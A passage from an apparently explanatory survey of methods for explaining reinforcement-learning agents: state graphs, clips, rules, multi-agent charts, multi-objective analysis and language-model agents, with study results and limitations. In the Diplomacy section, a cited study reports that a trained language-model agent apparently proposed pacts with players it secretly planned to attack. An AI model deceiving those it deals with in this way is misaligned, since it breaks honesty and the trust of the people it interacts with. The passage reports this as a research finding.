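| Graphs of grouped states | The stages of the agent's behaviour and their order | Exact timing, and rare conditions inside large groups | Recorded runs and, for most methods, named features; sometimes values or written statements | Engineers; other people if the nodes have labels | Labelled graphs improved predictions in a simple task, but the rival graphs had no text |
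| Named concepts | What information the network holds or uses | How the concepts combine into a strategy, and any concept nobody thought of | Access to the network and labelled states, or a program that extracts objects | Mostly researchers | Very little; four chess grandmasters learned from examples |
| Clips | What the agent really does in the chosen moments | Its reasons, and anything outside the clips | Recorded runs; Q-values for most selection methods | Almost anyone | Often; they help people compare agents, but less reliably predict actions |
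| Reward charts | Which expected rewards decided an action | Whether the agent's expectations are correct | An agent trained with separate rewards | People who know what the rewards mean | They improved answers about priorities in two tasks |
| Written summaries | General habits and tendencies | Anything missing from the captions, and which claims are guesses | Captions and a language model | Almost anyone | People preferred them to video but didn't recognise agents better |
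| Trees and rules | The action for every state they cover | The long-term aim and, in a surrogate, some exceptions | Named features or predicates; Q-values for VIPER | People willing to trace conditions | People used them more efficiently than a network; little evidence on large trees |
| Programs and equations | How the agent calculates its action | The behaviour that results from the calculation | Named inputs and usually a simulator | People who can read code or algebra | Mostly size and running time instead of user tests |

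What the developers have access to may determine the choice of explanation. With only recordings, they can build a graph, select common and rare moments, or fit a simple surrogate, but they can't check what the agent would do in a new situation. If they can also query the policy, they can test a rule on any state they can describe. If they have a simulator as well, users can ask for a situation that isn't in the recordings, such as a corridor with a red light, and watch what happens.

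## Do these methods work for large, multi-agent and language-model systems?

Most of the agents described so far act alone, pursue a single reward and have states described by a few features. Each kind of explanation becomes harder to use in larger systems, because rules grow with the number of features, graphs grow with the number of distinct situations, and summaries cover less as behaviour becomes more varied. Baier and colleagues add that a complex policy can be even harder to communicate when there are several objectives or when agents observe only part of their surroundings.

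### How each family grows

If an expert describes the states of a task with n yes/no predicates, a graph could need a node for each combination of answers, or 2ⁿ nodes. A rule can require each predicate to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so there are 3ⁿ possible conditions. Ten predicates give up to 1,024 nodes and 59,049 conditions, and 20 give up to about a million nodes and 3.5 billion conditions.

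Agents usually reach only a small part of this space, but that part can still be too large to read. Coarser groups and shorter rules help, but they leave out rare cases. McCarthy and colleagues expect any method to involve this trade-off between the complexity of a summary and what people can process.

A video summary can stay the same length as an agent's behaviour becomes more varied, but it then shows a smaller share of that behaviour. Five clips could show the corridor robot under every colour of light. If the corridor had two lights with five colours each, there would be 25 combinations, and five clips could show at most a fifth of them.

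Fidelity is also harder to check in a task with more situations, because the same number of recordings covers less of the task. Veronese and colleagues point out that methods that group states often rely on a limited set of recordings and have no formal way to measure whether the groups apply to new situations.

### Charts for a team of robots

Each agent in a team has its own predicates, so the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a drone and two ground robots on a search-and-rescue mission. Six predicates for each of the three robots allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. The trained team reached only 63 of them, but the graph still had 577 transitions, which is too many for most readers to follow.

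The researchers therefore reduced the graph to a chart:

1. Build a graph in which each node describes the whole team, and count how often each transition occurs.
2. Find the most probable route from the start to the end of the mission. Each arrow has a length of −log(probability), so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds this route.
3. Keep only the steps at which a robot completes a task.

The result for this team is small enough to read at a glance:

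| Robot | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | rescues the victim | – | fights the fire |
| Ground robot 1 | – | removes the obstacle | – |
| Ground robot 2 | rescues the victim | removes the obstacle | – |

The chart shows which agents work together and in what order, but only for the most probable route, which may still be uncommon. If a route has seven transitions, each with a probability of 0.8, the team follows the whole route in only 21% of runs.

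In a study of 116 people, Boggess and colleagues compared these charts with animations of the same route. On average, participants answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with the animations. Each person gave four answers, and the reported significance test seems to treat all 464 as independent, but the gap is large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

A more important limitation is that the questions suited the format, as they did with reward charts. One asked which robots were required to remove an obstacle, and the chart lists the robots that removed it. Participants rated the charts significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

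Boggess and colleagues also adapted Hayes and Shah's method for answering questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" With four robots, the unmodified method did not finish within an hour on the search-and-rescue task. They added a filter that keeps only the robots, predicates and actions relevant to the question, which cut the time to 31 milliseconds. The filter also raised the number of correct answers people gave from 2.3 to 5.2 out of 6.

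The filter depends on someone knowing what is relevant, for example that a rescue needs both a drone and a ground robot. It is therefore less suitable for finding faults like the corridor robot's. Nobody would expect the colour of the light to matter, so the filter would probably remove it.

### Describing the partner

Another approach gives each agent its own graph but includes information about its partner. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) applies it to Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soups. The researchers described each state with ten predicates, two of which are about the partner. One gives what the partner is holding (five possible values), and the other gives the direction in which it stands (eight possible values).

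The ten predicates allow 37,324,800 states. The two that describe the partner multiply the number of states by 40, from 933,120. The researchers recorded 1,500 runs for each of five kitchens. If these runs lasted 400 steps each, like the training runs, one agent could have visited at most 1.6% of the possible states.

To test the graphs, the researchers used them to play in place of the original agent. When a state wasn't in the recordings, the graph used a recorded state that differed in one predicate, or chose at random if there was none. One version always took the agent's most frequent action, while another chose actions according to the recorded probabilities.

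The partner's position was essential in only one kitchen, where neither player has all the equipment needed to make soup alone. In most of the others, the graphs performed adequately without information about the partner, though including its position often improved their scores. The extra predicates are therefore worth including mainly when the task forces the agents to cooperate, and developers may not know in advance whether a less familiar task does.

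The version that always took the most frequent action scored higher than the original agents in two kitchens but failed in another, where the version with probabilities scored almost as well as the original. The researchers recommend the version with probabilities for explanations because it matched the original scores more consistently.

In the researchers' earlier cart-pole test, however, the correlation between the graph's and the original network's average cart movements was only 0.26, although their success rates were nearly the same (78.2% and 78.7%). The graphs' answers can also be hard to interpret. When the researchers asked why an agent holding a dish had not moved up in a certain state, the graph indicated that the agent would go left, and they could not tell why.

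### Why separate graphs hide coordination

If the graphs leave out the partner, a reader has to combine them, and the result can be wrong even when every graph is accurate. Suppose two robots share the corridor. One has to fetch the key while the other holds down a lever by the door:

| Share of runs | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | fetches the key | holds the lever |
| 30% | holds the lever | fetches the key |
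| 30% | holds the lever | waits |

Robot 1's graph would show it holding the lever in 60% of runs. Robot 2's graph would show it holding the lever in 40%, more often than it does anything else. A reader who takes the most likely task from each graph would expect both robots to hold the lever, which never happens. Each graph averages over what the other robot does, so it can't show that the robots' choices depend on each other. The reader would also miss that the team fails in 30% of runs because nobody fetches the key.

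Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, address this problem for teams in which each robot has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. The robots have no shared clock, so their recordings may not show which of two tasks came first. The method combines the recordings from one run into a single diagram:

1. List the tasks that each robot completed, in order.
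2. Draw one node for each task and label it with every robot that took part.
3. Draw an arrow between each robot's consecutive tasks.
4. Remove any arrow that a longer chain of arrows already implies.

For example, suppose robot 1 fetches the key, robot 2 clears some boxes, and they then open the door together. The key and box nodes would each have an arrow to the door node, but no arrow would connect them to each other because the order of those two tasks is unknown. The shared label on the door node shows that the robots cooperated, which would not be visible in two separate graphs.

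Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram preserves the order of each robot's tasks, but only for a single run of the policy. In their largest search-and-rescue task, with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. They report an average of eight nodes per diagram, compared with 534 for separate graphs placed side by side. However, the separate graphs cover all 100 runs, and the 100 diagrams together would have 800 nodes.

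The 100 diagrams have some regularity, since only six different arrow counts occur among them. But two diagrams with the same number of arrows can still differ in which robots do the tasks.

The researchers tested the method on 20 people, who saw the diagrams' contents as a table of which robots do which tasks and a list of rules about task order. The table and list covered the three most frequent plans in 100 runs. For comparison, participants also used separate graphs with each robot's most likely sequence highlighted. They answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another.

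Participants got 4.25 of 6 questions right with the combined summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs (p ≤ 0.01). Some of the answers could be read almost directly from the table and rules, so part of the gain may come from the format. The three most frequent plans would be much less informative for the nine-robot team, where they would cover only 3% of the recorded runs.

As in the 2022 study, people rated the new summaries significantly higher only on completeness (p ≤ 0.04), even though they already knew their scores when they gave the ratings. One significant result among seven ratings could be due to chance, but the same result in both studies makes this less likely. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the separate graphs because they resemble familiar flowcharts.

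The team also wrote answers to questions about when robots do a task, using "may" for conditions whose order was uncertain. In a second study, 21 people predicted behaviour better with these answers than with ones that left out the uncertainty, and rated them higher on all seven qualities. But for a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the method found no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones, so an answer listing them all would be accurate about the uncertainty but hardly readable.

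### Agents with several objectives

A single agent can also behave in many ways if its users can change its priorities. For example, a user might give speed a weight of 0.75 and saving energy a weight of 0.25, and someone else might do the reverse. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, try to identify the behaviours that produce each balance between objectives:

1. For each setting of the weights, record 25 runs of the trained agent.
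2. Cut the runs into stretches of 20 steps and group similar stretches.
3. Train a smaller copy of the agent on all the recordings, then train further copies that each leave out one group.
4. Compare the copies' returns on each objective.

If leaving out a group raises one return and lowers the other, the group probably affects the balance between them. The table shows the returns with equal weights for a simulated two-legged runner.

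| Recordings used to train the copy | Speed | Saving energy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without group 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without group 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without group 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

In videos of typical stretches, the runner took small, slow hops in group 0 and longer, faster strides in groups 1 and 2. This difference would explain why copies became faster without the slow hops of group 0 and slower without the strides of group 2. It doesn't explain the result for group 1, because copies also became faster without its long strides. The paper's discussion section reverses the result for group 0.

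The copies are another source of error. For a simulated swimmer with equal weights, the original agent's return for speed was 130, while the copy trained on all the recordings reached 100. For two of the three groups, leaving the group out had a smaller effect than this gap. Some of the measured effects may therefore reflect how the copies trained rather than how the original agent behaves.

TREX also requires a lot of training. The runner needed 15 copies for three settings of the weights, and each additional setting needs new copies. Rajapakse and colleagues did not test the explanations on people.

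### Language-model agents

There still seems to be no thoroughly tested explanation of the whole policy for language models trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent's state is the text it has read and written so far, so there is no short list of features for a tree or graph to use. Some training methods also don't produce the values that HIGHLIGHTS needs. GRPO, for example, compares each run's return with the average of a group of runs and doesn't learn a value for each state.

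In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. Each game's record is about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The researchers looked for changes in the agent's behaviour over 25 rounds of training, mostly using a sample of 900 games.

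One of their methods summarises in stages, as SySLLM does, but needs no captioner because the records are already text. A language model summarises each game in about 10,000 tokens, then shortens the 36 summaries from each round to 10,000 tokens in total, less than 0.6% of the original length. Another model reads the results and proposes hypotheses about how the agent changed.

The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns another network's activations into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Yan and colleagues ran a separate language model over the games and took the features from its activations, so the features describe the text of the games, not the agent's internal concepts. They selected features that became more common or less common during training and had a language model group those with similar meanings.

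To test the hypotheses, the researchers gave language models two 250-token passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved the answers.

| Source of the hypotheses | Passed |
|---|---|
| Groups of features | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) |

Successful hypotheses included that the agent corrected itself mid-thought and that it adopted the persona of Napoleon. The test favoured such features because they show in a short passage and because the researchers chose one of the two passages to match the hypothesis. One hypothesis from the summaries was that the agent proposed pacts with powers it secretly planned to attack, and this behaviour would be hard to recognise in 250 tokens.

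The hypotheses helped people less than they helped the language models. Three experts rated the hypotheses from the summaries highly, but Yan and colleagues found that most of them were not useful in practice and even features that seemed interesting "may be worse than useless to humans". But when the researchers added some of the findings to an untrained agent's instructions, its score rose by 14.2%.

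These tests measure whether a hypothesis distinguishes early from late training, not whether it predicts what the final agent will do. They would not detect a habit the model had from the start, however much it affected the agent's play.

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) build graphs from the records of language-model agents that fix software, use websites or serve customers. They reduce each message to a type of activity, such as "search" or "edit", and make one node for each type plus one for the start. An arrow means that one activity directly followed another in the records. Across 12 datasets, the graphs had only 7 to 43 nodes.

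Cho and colleagues measure fidelity on new runs as

replay fitness = steps that the graph can follow ÷ all steps in the run

The scores were close to 1, but they are a weak test of an explanation. For the corridor robot, the graph would have nodes for "left", "right" and "wait". If the records included red lights, the graph would also have an arrow from "right" to "wait". It could then follow every run perfectly without showing that the light matters.

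In the datasets that Cho and colleagues checked, the graphs ruled out all random sequences of activities and at least 99.9% of shuffled real ones. The graphs are also useful for monitoring. A classifier using features calculated from the graph ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one up to 94% of the time.

These graphs are less useful for telling policies apart. In a set of customer-service tasks, one graph built from the records of four language models fitted each model perfectly. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and tasks shape the graph more than the model does. The perfect fit is partly due to the method, since a graph built from all four models' records will contain nearly every step each model took. A reader could not use the graph to learn how one model's strategy differs from another's.

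Nodes that describe more than the type of action might help. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, 2026) makes these possible by using a language model to guide the choice of abstract steps before building the graph, and demonstrates this on an agent that tests the security of 12 vulnerable machines. However, the language model has to identify which details of a long text affected the agent's choice.
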